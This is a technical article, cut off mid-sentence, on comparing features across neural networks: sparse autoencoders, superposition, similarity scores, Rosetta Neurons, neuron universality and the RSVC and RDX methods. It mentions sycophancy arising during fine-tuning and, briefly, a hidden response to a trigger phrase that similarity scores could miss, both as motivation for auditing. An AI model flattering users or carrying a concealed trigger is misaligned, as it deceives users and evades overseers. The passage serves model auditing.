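# Finding and Comparing Features Across Neural Networks

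## What it means for two networks to share a feature

A neural network turns an input, such as an image or a stretch of text, into an output through many steps of arithmetic. Training sets the constants in those steps, which are called weights. Two networks can give nearly the same outputs after very different training, and two copies of one network can behave differently after one of them is trained further (fine-tuned). To explain either case, researchers look at the numbers each network computes between input and output. A feature is a property of the input that those numbers represent, such as a curve in an image or the fact that a sentence is in Korean. Comparing two networks means working out which features they share and which only one of them has.

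The search for differences is called model diffing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, observe that many worrying behaviors, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), arise during fine-tuning, so it helps to know which features fine-tuning introduced or strengthened. But "the same feature" has no obvious meaning across two networks, because they have no common coordinate system.

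### Activations, and why the numbering of neurons is arbitrary

For each input, a layer of a neural network computes a list of numbers called the activation vector, and each position in the list is a neuron. Stacking the vectors that a layer of $D$ neurons computes for $N$ inputs gives an $N \times D$ matrix $R$, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) base their survey of comparison methods, *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, on this matrix, and nearly everything below starts from two such matrices.

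Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry one vector per token from layer to layer. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms each token's vector separately. Both blocks read from the stream and add their result back to it. Leaving out a normalization step, layer $\ell$ computes

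$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The stream at any depth is therefore the token's starting vector plus the sum of everything that earlier blocks wrote.

Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with the weights that lead in and out of each, does not change the network's output for any input, because every later sum has the same terms in a different order. A layer of 512 neurons therefore has 512! possible orders (a number with more than 1,100 digits), all of which compute the same function. Training starts from random weights, and nothing in the training objective favors one order over another. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2020) says that hidden neurons in different networks have "no natural correspondence". Even if two networks learned the same 512 neurons, neuron 5 of one would almost certainly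 not be neuron 5 of the other.

For some layers, the axes are arbitrary. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives the example of word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at a model's input. Multiplying every embedding by an invertible matrix $M$, and applying $M^{-1}$ to the weights that follow, changes the coordinates but not the model's output. The paper calls this a space without a privileged basis. The hidden neurons of an MLP do have a privileged basis, because a function such as ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero) acts on each neuron separately, and rotating the axes would change its effect. The residual stream has no such step, so "neuron 5 of the residual stream" is an arbitrary axis even within one network.

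Fine-tuned copies are a partial exception because they start from their parent's weights and so inherit its numbering. However, Barez and colleagues warn that fine-tuning can rotate the directions of some features.

### Features as directions, and superposition

If single neurons are the wrong unit, the usual replacement is a direction in activation space. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a feature corresponds to a fixed direction $\phi$. The projection of an activation vector on $\phi$ measures how strongly the feature is present, and adding a multiple of $\phi$ to the vector changes the network's behavior accordingly. An activation vector is then approximately a weighted sum of feature directions. Barez and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all concepts work this way, from a weaker one, in which only some do. They list several counterexamples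 to the strong version, including concepts that lie along curved surfaces, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation. The weaker version has decent support, since simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts from activations.

The directions often don't line up with neurons. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) mentions a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and another in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them directions that are only nearly at right angles.

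Elhage and colleagues showed that a very small network can store more features than its hidden layer has dimensions. The network compresses a list of feature values $x$ with a matrix $W$ and recovers it as $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$. They trained it to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, it kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, it stored additional features, with some interference between them.

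Rarity matters because features that are active together can distort each other's readings. Suppose five features have directions spaced evenly around a plane, 72 degrees apart, and every bias is −0.31. If only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, its own reading is 0.69. Each neighbor receives cos 72° ≈ 0.31, which the bias cancels, and the other two readings are negative, so ReLU sets them to zero. If features 1 and 3 are both active at strength 1, each subtracts 0.81 from the other's reading, and after the bias and ReLU both readings are zero. Feature 2, which lies between them, receives 0.31 from each and has a reading of 0.31 after the bias. The readout therefore misses both features that are present and shows one that is absent. Such errors are tolerable only if the features seldom occur together.

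Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it, because they can arise without it. Bricken and colleagues consider a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features, each of which predicts a different next token. The prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.8$ if the neuron responds to one feature and $\ln 2 \approx 0.7$ if it responds to two, so training would favor a polysemantic neuron even without superposition. Whether or not superposition is the cause, matching neurons one to one can fail even when two networks represent exactly the same features, because each network may have mixed them differently.

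### The sparse autoencoder

To look for directions without knowing in advance what they mean, researchers train a second, small network on the activations of the first. This sparse autoencoder (SAE) has an encoder, which turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list of mostly zero numbers, and a decoder, which rebuilds $x$ from that list. In the version of Bricken and colleagues,

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_d) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i .$$

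Each entry $f_i$ is the activation of one latent, and $d_i$, a column of the decoder matrix, is that latent's decoder vector: the direction it adds to the rebuilt activation. The full set of decoder vectors is the dictionary. It is larger than the space it describes. Bricken and colleagues decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into as few as 512 and as many as 131,072 latents, training on 8 billion activation vectors. Training minimizes

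$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x),$$

where the left-hand term rewards accurate reconstruction and the right-hand one, the L1 penalty, rewards small activations. The decoder vectors normally have length 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could shrink every $f_i$, lengthen every $d_i$ to compensate, and lower the penalty without using fewer latents.

The L1 penalty causes shrinkage. Suppose a single latent with the right direction should have strength $a$. Minimizing $(a-f)^2 + \lambda f$ gives $f = a - \lambda/2$, so the latent always comes out too weak, and it is zero if $a$ is below $\lambda/2$. Two newer rules avoid this by limiting the number of active latents without penalizing their size. TopK keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs for each input and sets the others to zero. Barez and colleagues give values of $k$ from 32 to 150 as common. BatchTopK keeps the largest $Bk$ outputs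 across a batch of $B$ inputs, so a complicated input can have more active latents than a simple one. With $k = 2$ and two inputs whose encoder outputs are (9, 8, 7, 1) and (3, 2, 1, 0), TopK keeps 9 and 8 for the first input and 3 and 2 for the second, whereas BatchTopK keeps 9, 8 and 7 for the first and only 3 for the second. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the comparison within the batch, so that the result for one input does not depend on the others.

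A latent is only a candidate for a feature. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that no method relying on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data. The L1 penalty pushes toward merging them. Two perpendicular directions, each active at strength 1, incur a penalty of 2, while one latent along their diagonal rebuilds the same vector with a penalty of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The dictionary also depends on the random seed. Barez and colleagues report that retraining an SAE on the same data with a different seed often reproduces fewer than half of its latents, although broader groups of related latents reappear more consistently. A latent may therefore lack a match in the other network's dictionary because of how the dictionary was trained, not because the networks differ.

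### Three tests of sameness

We could use at least three tests to decide whether a candidate feature from one network is the same as a candidate from another, and the tests don't always give the same result.

**The input test** checks whether both candidates activate on the same inputs. Researchers run the same texts or images through both networks, record each candidate's activation on every input, and correlate the two sets of activations. This is the easiest test to apply to unrelated networks because it doesn't use their coordinates. Its weakness is that the result depends on the choice of inputs. For example, a latent for Korean text and a latent for Korean news will look identical if all the Korean text in the collection is news.

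**The direction test** compares the directions of the two decoder vectors, usually by their cosine (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones). In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions is typically around 0.016 in magnitude, so even 0.3 is far above chance. The cosine can be computed directly between a model and its fine-tuned copy, but for unrelated networks it is meaningful only after fitting a map from one space to the other. The orthogonal Procrustes method, for example, finds the rotation or reflection $Q$ that minimizes $\|RQ - R'\|$ over the two activation matrices, while linear regression allows any linear map. A map flexible enough to align any two representations would make the test uninformative. Klabunde and colleagues relay the objection that, if arbitrary invertible maps are allowed and a layer has more neurons than there are inputs, all representations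 of full rank count as equivalent.

**The effect test** asks whether the two candidates do the same thing to the output. The standard tool is steering, which means adding a direction to a network's activations while it runs,

$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ is the direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength, and then measuring how the output changes. One can also remove a latent's contribution and see what is lost. Since an SAE learns only to rebuild activations, with no information about what they do downstream, Bricken and colleagues use these effects as a separate check on a latent's meaning. The check has its own limits, because a direction that steers well on one set of prompts may do little on another.

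Two latents can pass some tests for a shared feature and fail others. In a hypothetical example, networks A and B each have a latent that activates on the ingredient lists of recipes. Over 100,000 shared tokens, the two activations correlate at 0.94, and after a fitted rotation the decoder vectors have a cosine of 0.88, so the pair passes the input test and the direction test. Steering with A's latent makes words like "grams" and "teaspoon" much more likely, but steering with B's has no measurable effect because B's later layers don't use that direction. Latents can also have similar effects but different inputs. One might activate after a user complains and another after a computer program fails, yet steering with either could make the word "sorry" more likely.

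The same problem arises in real networks, though less neatly. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) sorts latents by whether they are more sensitive to the input or have more influence on the output, a distinction that would be pointless if the input test and the effect test always agreed. The input and direction tests also disagree in some cases. Earlier work by Yun and colleagues counted a feature as the same across layers if its direction stayed the same. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (2024), Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues instead used a crosscoder (an SAE trained on several sets of activations at once), which treats a feature as the same if it activates on the same data. In an 18-layer model, they found that most latents' directions were far more stable from layer to layer than chance would allow but still drifted substantially, even across layers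 where the latent remained strong. The direction test would have split many of these latents into several features.

The different tests for whether two networks share a feature are probably correlated in practice. Lindsey and colleagues cite a finding by Bricken and colleagues that matching features in different models have the same direct influence on which token comes next, apart from noise due to superposition. Still, a claim that two networks share a feature is incomplete unless it specifies which test the researchers ran.

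### Scores for whole representations

Much of the older literature avoids the question by comparing entire layers. Four approaches come up most often.

- Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which comes from neuroscience, computes within each network how similar every pair of inputs looks, which gives an $N \times N$ table. It then correlates the two tables. Neurons never need matching, because both tables have inputs for rows and columns.
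- SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) discards the directions with the least variance, typically keeping enough to explain 99 percent. It then finds the weighted sum of neurons in one network that correlates best with a weighted sum in the other, repeats this for further, uncorrelated sums, and averages the correlations.
- CKA (centered kernel alignment) also compares tables of similarities between inputs. For activation matrices $X$ and $Y$ with centered columns, *System identification of neural systems* (2023) gives its linear form as $\|Y^\top X\|_F^2 \,/\, (\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F)$, where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1, and rotating either space leaves it unchanged.
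- Model stitching feeds one network's activations into the later layers of another through a small translation layer, and measures how well the hybrid performs.

Similarity measures such as linear CKA give one number per pair of layers, and very different situations can produce the same number. Suppose two networks each have 100 independent features, all equally strong and at right angles. If they share 90 features and differ in 10, linear CKA is 0.90, regardless of which 10 differ. It is also 0.90 if the networks share all 100 features but each feature correlates with its counterpart at only 0.95.

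CKA is even less sensitive to differences in weak features, because it weights directions by how much they vary. Suppose two networks agree perfectly on 99 features, and one of them has an extra feature with a hundredth of the usual variance, as a rarely active feature might. CKA is then about 0.9999995. If the extra feature is a hidden response to a trigger phrase, an auditor would see almost no sign of it in the score.

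A high similarity score between two networks' representations does not guarantee similar behavior. Klabunde and colleagues stress that similar representations can lead to different outputs and that similar outputs can come from different representations. The only fairly safe inference is that if two networks' outputs differ clearly, their activations must differ at some layer, unless the final layer accounts for the whole difference. Similarity scores measure how alike two layers are overall, but identifying the features that differ takes a longer procedure.

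### Six stages of a comparison

Methods that name features differ a lot in detail, but most can be described as six stages, each producing the input for the next.

| Stage | What researchers do | What the stage passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Collect and align activations | Run the same inputs through both networks, make the rows correspond and, if necessary, fit a map between the spaces | A matrix for each network |
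| Extract candidates | Take single neurons, or train an SAE or a similar method | A dictionary of candidate directions with their activations |
| Search for counterparts or differences | Apply the input test or the direction test across candidates | A list of pairs, and of candidates without a partner |
| Select | Score the list and keep the entries worth a closer look | A ranked list |
| Label | Examine the inputs that activate each candidate and describe what they have in common, often with a language model | A short text, which may read well and still be wrong |
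| Test by intervention | Steer with the candidate or remove it, and compare outputs | A measured effect |

The boundaries between these steps vary from study to study. A crosscoder extracts candidates and pairs them in a single training run, and a study of single neurons can take its candidates straight from the columns of the activation matrix. Some studies stop at the ranked list or the label without testing effects, so their results concern what the networks detect. Mistakes in early steps also affect later ones. If the inputs contain no Korean text, no Korean feature will enter the dictionary, and if an SAE merges two features in one network but not in the other, the search will find a difference that the networks do not have. Careful labeling won't fix either problem. An intervention may expose the spurious difference if it steers both networks, not just the one that seems to have the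 extra feature.

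## Matching single neurons across models

Neurons are the easiest candidate features to obtain, because a network already has them. Matching neurons doesn't require training a dictionary, so a dictionary's training errors can't distort the comparison. The method depends on separately trained networks having some neurons that respond to the same things.

Yixuan Li, Jason Yosinski and colleagues looked for matching neurons in *Convergent Learning* (2015). They trained several copies of one image classifier from different random weights and correlated each copy's neurons with those of the others. The copies reliably shared some features but not all. Sometimes a group of neurons in one copy covered the same directions as a group in another, although the individual neurons did not correspond.

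### Rosetta Neurons, step by step

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) extends the search to networks that differ in architecture, training data and task. It covers eight image models, five of which analyze images. Of these five, one learned from class labels, one (CLIP) from captions, and three (MAE and two versions of DINO) from images alone. The remaining three models, BigGAN, StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN-XL, are generators, which turn random numbers into pictures.

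A generator can't take a photograph as input, so the researchers had one generator produce 1,600 images and recorded its internal activations for each. They then passed the images to the five other models. This gives activations from all the networks on the same images, with no human labels.

A unit in these models produces a grid of values for each image, one per region, which the researchers call an activation map. The grids differ in size from layer to layer. To compare a 7 × 7 map with a 28 × 28 one, the procedure stretches the smaller map to 28 × 28 and fills the gaps by interpolation. It then correlates every unit of the generator with every unit of an image model, across all layers:

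$$r(a,b) = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(b_t - \bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (b_t - \bar b)^2}},$$

where $t$ runs over every position in every image.

Correlation is suited to matching neurons across networks because it ignores differences in scale, and two networks' activations may be on different scales. Suppose that at four positions unit A has activations 0, 1, 2 and 5, and unit B has 10, 30, 50 and 110. The means are 2 and 50, so A's deviations are −2, −1, 0 and 3, and B's are −40, −20, 0 and 60. The products of the paired deviations add up to 280. The denominator is √14 × √5,600, which is also 280, so the correlation is 1. B is 20 times A plus 10; subtracting the mean removes the 10, and dividing by the spread removes the 20. A third unit, C, has activations 1, 2, 4 and 1. These values are far closer to A's than B's are, but C's correlation with A is −0.11, because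 C is at its lowest where A is at its highest.

The next step keeps only mutual nearest neighbors, which the researchers call "best buddies". A pair survives if each unit is among the other's $K$ most correlated units, with $K = 5$ in the experiments. With $K = 1$, for example, if two generator units both correlate best with the same DINO unit, at 0.8 and 0.6, only the first can be that unit's best match, and the second has no partner. A one-to-one assignment would instead match the second unit to a different DINO unit if possible. The rule uses only rank and sets no minimum correlation, so a weakly correlated pair can survive if neither unit has a better match.

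The procedure then combines pairs that share a generator unit into sets that span all the models. It keeps a generator unit only if that unit has a surviving partner in every image model, and the unit and its partners form one set. It never compares the image models with each other directly, so the partners in a set may not correlate with each other. If a generator unit correlates at 0.7 with a unit in DINO and at 0.7 with one in CLIP, the correlation between the DINO and CLIP units can be as low as −0.02. Such a low correlation is unlikely, but the procedure does not rule it out.

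Several generator units may respond to nearly the same thing, such as edges or faces. The last step therefore matches the generator against itself by the same rule and puts two sets in one cluster if their generator units are mutual neighbors. This typically leaves around 50 concepts per dictionary. Each dictionary is built for one collection of images, such as a single class, so this is not a count of everything the models share. For pictures of tench, a kind of fish, the clusters include the fish, a person's head, hand and shirt, and also contour, shading and skin tone. A method that started from human-labeled objects could easily have missed the last three.

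Including a generator in the comparison also makes it possible to test the matches by generating new images. The researchers recorded the maps of an image model's matched units on a photograph, then searched for a generator input that would produce the same maps in the generator's matched units. When the photographs showed dogs, a generator trained only on cats produced cats in the same poses. Repeating the search for a single matched pair produced varied images that shared one feature, which showed that one apparent "hat" concept was really the color red. When the researchers used the matches to help StyleGAN-XL reproduce 5,000 real photographs, pixel accuracy (the peak signal-to-noise ratio) rose from 13.99 to 15.42, while a measure of perceptual error fell only from 0.48 to 0.46.

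These results make it unlikely that the matches are statistical accidents, but they are not an effect test. The search changes the generator's input rather than the unit itself, so it finds images that go with a pattern of activation without intervening on the image model.

### Language models and the effect of size

In 2024 Wes Gurnee and colleagues applied neuron matching to language models in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They compared GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds, correlating the activations of every pair of neurons across models over 100 million tokens. Although the models differed only in their seed, just 1 to 5 percent of neurons were universal, meaning that they consistently activated on the same inputs as a counterpart in another model.

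Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, asked how the number of matches changes as models grow. Their language models came from four families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen-2.5) and had roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They paired models of similar size from different families, ran the same text of about 10 million tokens through both, and correlated the MLP neurons. For vision, they compared OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio models of up to 5 billion parameters with image generators, using 50,000 generated pictures. They counted two neurons as a match only if each was the other's single nearest neighbor, which is a stricter rule than the 2023 one.

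The number of matches followed a power law, $|\mathcal{R}| = c\,x^{\alpha}$, where $x$ is the average number of neurons in the two models and $\alpha$ lay between about 0.5 and 0.7. The language models ranged from about 40,000 to 2 million neurons, a factor of 50. Over that range, the number of matched neurons therefore grows by a factor of 7 to 15, but their share of all neurons, already a minority in the smallest models, falls to between 14 and 31 percent of its value there.

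A larger pool of neurons also creates more chances for accidental matches, so the researchers repeated the procedure on untrained networks. They found few matches and no steady increase with size. In trained networks, the trend disappeared when they scrambled the pairing of the two models' inputs.

The matched neurons also became more selective as models grew, and more of them were monosemantic, meaning they responded to one coherent kind of input. The unmatched neurons remained less selective. In larger models, the matched neurons shifted toward specialized subjects such as code and mathematics. The researchers used the neurons' activations to select text from one code domain. Further training on this text worked as well as training on text with the correct domain labels.

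Dravid and colleagues explain the pattern by assuming that features compete for a limited number of neurons. The most useful features each get a neuron largely to themselves, and the rest share neurons in combinations that differ between networks. If so, part of the contrast in selectivity comes from how the neurons were selected. A neuron that mixes five features in proportions specific to its network will rarely have a close match, so any matching rule favors neurons with one dominant feature. The gap also widens with size, which is more informative because a fixed matching rule would not obviously produce that effect.

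### Are neurons the right candidates?

A neuron without a match could be such a mixture, or it could respond to one specific thing that the other network handles differently. Which is more common depends on how interpretable neurons are in general, a question that became a public dispute in autumn 2026.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay published by the interpretability company Goodfire in October 2026, Nick Cammarata argues that the field gave up on neurons too early. He helped build the case against them. He recalls that the median neuron in the small language model of Bricken and colleagues scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and that an OpenAI project he started in 2023 counted about 1.7 percent of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure. He now blames much of this on poor tools and poorly designed networks rather than superposition. For example, he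 now interprets the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces and car fronts as a detector of V shapes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, and rounded shapes reduce its activation.

Cammarata's other evidence from InceptionV1 is harder to attribute to clever labeling. Almost no neurons in the model's last layer were interpretable when researchers first studied it. He judges 99 to 100 percent of them easily interpretable after changes to the architecture that kept the model size and training data the same. If that judgment is right, a shortage of neurons can't have been the main reason the original layer was hard to interpret.

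For language models, Cammarata relies on a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". By its estimate, roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Counting poles instead of whole neurons raises the share with one main job, because a neuron with one meaning when positive and an unrelated one when negative counts as two clean poles. Cammarata adds that the figures depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what one accepts as a single job. He attributes many apparent mixtures to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron acquires related meanings during training. For example, one neuron began by detecting "iy" and went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself".

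The 1.7 and 90 percent figures come from different models and different standards, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in his newsletter, thezvi. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives a closer comparison. Cammarata returned to GPT-2 XL, the model behind the 1.7 percent figure, and now thinks that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The neurons are the same as in 2023, so the whole rise comes from better tools, a looser standard, or both.

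Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objects that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, IBTimes UK reports. *The Beauty of Something Grown*, a sympathetic commentary in Hyperdimensional, illustrates the difficulty with an invented neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles. These seem unrelated, but all of them come from Italy. The neuron could really be responding to that connection, but a determined reader can find something in common in almost any list, so the label has to predict the neuron's response to inputs that nobody used in writing it.

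Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran that test in Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They had AI agents write descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a description, a second model could distinguish text that activated the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. When a neuron was removed, simulating its strong activations from its description undid 73 percent of the restorable damage. These results are better evidence than the audit, although random text is an easy contrast. The description of a neuron for Italian products should also be tested against text about German products. Tigges and colleagues find that most neurons have a single or clearly dominant role, and they accept that some are genuinely polysemantic.

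It probably helps that their model is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many MLP blocks. Cammarata thinks such models and dense ones are roughly similar in this respect, but Herbst, Wermter and Lee, in *The Expert Strikes Back*, found neurons in the experts consistently less polysemantic. Explaining a single prediction may also involve many more neurons in a larger model, even if each is easier to read. Tigges and colleagues could switch off the weakest 92.2 percent of expert-neuron activations at each step and raise the model's prediction loss by only 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) allowed the same rise in loss in 23 open models. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but the number needed rose about twentyfold.

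*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) defines a neuron's meaning by what it adds to the output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model toward "John" both in a question about the password cracker John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel, though the two inputs look unrelated. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less, though a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. Rosetta matching compares neurons only by what activates them, so it can't detect when two neurons with different triggers have the same effect on the output.

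Neurons now look like better candidates than they did in 2023, though the 90 percent figure depends too much on judgment to be strong evidence. Even perfectly readable neurons would not be enough to compare networks, because two networks can divide the same subject differently.

### What each stage passes on and loses

| Stage in *Rosetta Neurons* | Passed on | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Run shared inputs | Activation maps for 1,600 generated images | Anything the generator does not draw |
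| Take units as candidates | Every unit in every layer | Features that no single unit carries |
| Correlate | One number per pair | Strength of activation; counterparts with the opposite sign |
| Keep mutual neighbors | A list of pairs | Units whose best match has closer partners |
| Merge through the generator | Sets with a unit from every model | Features missing from even one model |
| Cluster | About 50 concepts | Small differences between similar units |

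The merging step makes the method a poor fit for model diffing. Each dictionary merges six networks, one generator and the five image models. The final dictionary leaves out any feature that is present in five of them but absent from the sixth, which is the kind of feature an auditor would most want to see. Checking the unmatched units doesn't help much, because a unit can lack a match for any of the reasons in the right-hand column.

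Single-neuron matching loses the most when features are spread over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, even though those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. Cammarata describes a similar case in vision, where a small network has one neuron for cars and a larger one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. Suppose the small network's car neuron is on at 1 percent of positions, and the larger network divides exactly those positions equally among ten neurons. Each of the ten then correlates with the car neuron at only about 0.31, although their sum correlates with it perfectly. Under the 2026 study's rule, at most one of the ten pairs is kept, so at least nine of the larger network's neurons count as having no counterpart in the small network.

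## Comparing the visual concepts of two image models

One-to-one pairing misses the match between the small network's car neuron and the larger network's ten car neurons, but predicting the small network's neuron from all ten at once would recover it. Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts (RSVC), a 2025 method, uses predictions of this kind. Representational Difference Explanations (RDX), from the same year and the same three researchers, compares which images each network places close together, rather than neurons or directions. Both methods return sets of images that show what two image models share or don't share.

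In one earlier attempt, *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from three object detectors and measured how much the image regions that activated the concepts overlapped.

### How RSVC extracts concepts

In *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) compare two models one image class at a time. For the class "blue jay", they collect the images that a model classifies as blue jays, including those it misclassifies, because they also want concepts that help explain mistakes.

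A photograph of a blue jay also contains other things, such as sky and branches. The researchers therefore cut each image into 16 evenly spaced patches, enlarge each patch to full size and run it through the network. They call the patches concept proposals, because a patch is more likely than a whole photograph to show a single visual concept. The networks trained on random crops, so the enlarged patches are similar to images they trained on.

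Each patch gives one activation vector at the chosen layer, and $n$ patches give a matrix $A$ with $n$ rows. Matrix factorization approximates it as a product of two smaller matrices:

$$A \approx UW.$$

Each of the $k$ rows of $W$ is a concept vector, a direction in activation space. Each row of $U$ holds one patch's coefficients, which measure how strongly each concept is present in that patch. If the concept vectors are (2, 0, 1) for a blue jay's tail and (0, 1, 1) for sky, a patch with activation (4, 3, 5) has coefficients 2 and 3. We can identify a concept by looking at the patches where its coefficients are largest.

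The rows of $W$ correspond to an SAE's decoder vectors, and the columns of $U$ to the activations of its latents. But the dictionary is tiny, with $k = 10$ concepts per class, and coefficients can't be negative. It also has no encoder, so finding the coefficients for a new patch requires solving a small fitting problem.

That becomes necessary because the two models don't classify the same images as blue jays. Row 5 of $U_1$ might describe a patch of tail feathers, and row 5 of $U_2$ a patch of sky from a different photograph. Correlating a column of $U_1$ with a column of $U_2$ would then be meaningless. RSVC takes the union of the two image sets, runs all of its patches through both models, and recomputes each model's coefficients while keeping that model's concept vectors fixed:

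$$\min_{U_1 \ge 0} \|A_1 - U_1 W_1\|^2 .$$

Every row now refers to the same patch in both models. The union also includes images that only one model assigned to the class.

### Scoring a concept across models

Maximum concept similarity takes less computation than RSVC's other score. For each concept in one model, it is the highest correlation with any concept in the other. Like neuron matching, it underestimates similarity when one model's factorization combines what the other's separates, such as a dog's ears and snout. The researchers treat it as a noisy lower bound and use it for quick comparisons across many layers.

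For the main score, a linear regression predicts each of model 1's concepts from all of model 2's activations:

$$\min_{M} \tfrac{1}{n}\|A_2 M - U_1\|^2 + \lambda \|M\|_1 .$$

The L1 penalty, with $\lambda = 0.1$, restricts the regression to a few neurons. Cross-model concept similarity is the correlation between predicted and actual coefficients on held-out images. The researchers also predict model 1's concepts from its own activations. This same-model score shows how predictable a concept is at best, and it is not especially high for some important concepts in vision transformers.

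A high cross-model score means that model 2's activations linearly encode the information, but model 2 may not have a single matching concept. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between translating one model's representation into another's and matching concepts one to one. In the paper's experiments with SAEs, training for one property did not reliably produce the other.

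For concepts with low scores, RSVC shows three collages: the patches with the largest actual coefficients, those for which the regression's prediction is far too high, and those for which it is far too low. The top patches alone can be misleading, because two concepts may share them but be unrelated on all other patches. For example, one concept in ResNet-50, a convolutional network, responds to hands lifting a barbell. The coefficients predicted from ViT-S, a small vision transformer, were too high for weight plates and too low for people near gym equipment. ViT-S apparently has no feature for hands lifting weights.

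### What RSVC found

Kondapaneni and colleagues trained two networks on bird photographs with pink squares pasted onto some of them. For the first network, the square appeared on 70 percent of the pictures of one duck, the common eider, while for the second it appeared on half the pictures of every class, so it didn't help identify the bird. Both networks reached about 34 percent accuracy. RSVC found a pink-square concept in the first network, and its similarity score from the second was about 0. Two other concepts for the same duck, its black and white plumage and the water behind it, had very high similarity scores.

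The researchers then compared four pairs of ordinary models at the layer before the output. Three pairs were trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes: ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 (70.6 and 79.8 percent accurate), ViT-S and the larger ViT-L (81.3 and 85.8 percent), and ResNet-50 and ViT-S. The fourth pair was DINO and MAE, both fine-tuned on bird photographs. Most concepts scored above 0.6. DINO and MAE averaged 0.80. Two copies of DINO, fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights with different random seeds, averaged 0.89, so the difference in pretraining explains only part of why DINO and MAE scored below 1.

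An unshared concept might not affect a model's decisions. To test this, the researchers estimated each concept's importance from its influence on the model's output. They then replaced one column of $U_1$ with the coefficients predicted from model 2, rebuilt model 1's activations from $UW$, and passed them to model 1's final classifier. As a baseline, they repeated the replacement with coefficients predicted from model 1 itself.

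For important concepts, the worse the prediction from model 2, the more the classifier's output changed and the more often it chose a different class. Replacing unimportant concepts had no visible effect on the output probabilities. Most of the difference between models came from concepts of medium similarity and medium importance, although some models had important concepts that were nearly absent from the other model. The test measures agreement with the baseline's predictions rather than with the correct labels, so it shows that unshared concepts affect decisions but not that they make a model more accurate.

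A separate experiment suggests that the number of dissimilar concepts is only loosely related to accuracy. The researchers trained a ResNet-18 without 169 classes of waterbird, then retrained only its classifier on all the birds. Its accuracy was 25 percent, compared with 34 percent for a network trained on everything, but the number of dissimilar concepts rose only slightly. Ten concepts per class may be too coarse to capture what the network had failed to learn.

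### How RDX works without a dictionary

In *Representational Difference Explanations* (RDX), Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) argue that methods like RSVC extract concepts from each model separately, which produces partly overlapping concepts that are hard to interpret. Like representational similarity analysis, RDX starts with a table of relations between inputs for each model, but it looks for where the two tables differ instead of reducing the comparison to one number.

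Both models process the same $n$ images. For each image $i$ and each model, RDX sorts the other images by distance from $i$. The rank $D^{ij}$ is image $j$'s place in that order, so the nearest neighbor has rank 1. Ranks are comparable across models even if one model's activations are a hundred times larger. RDX then computes, for every pair,

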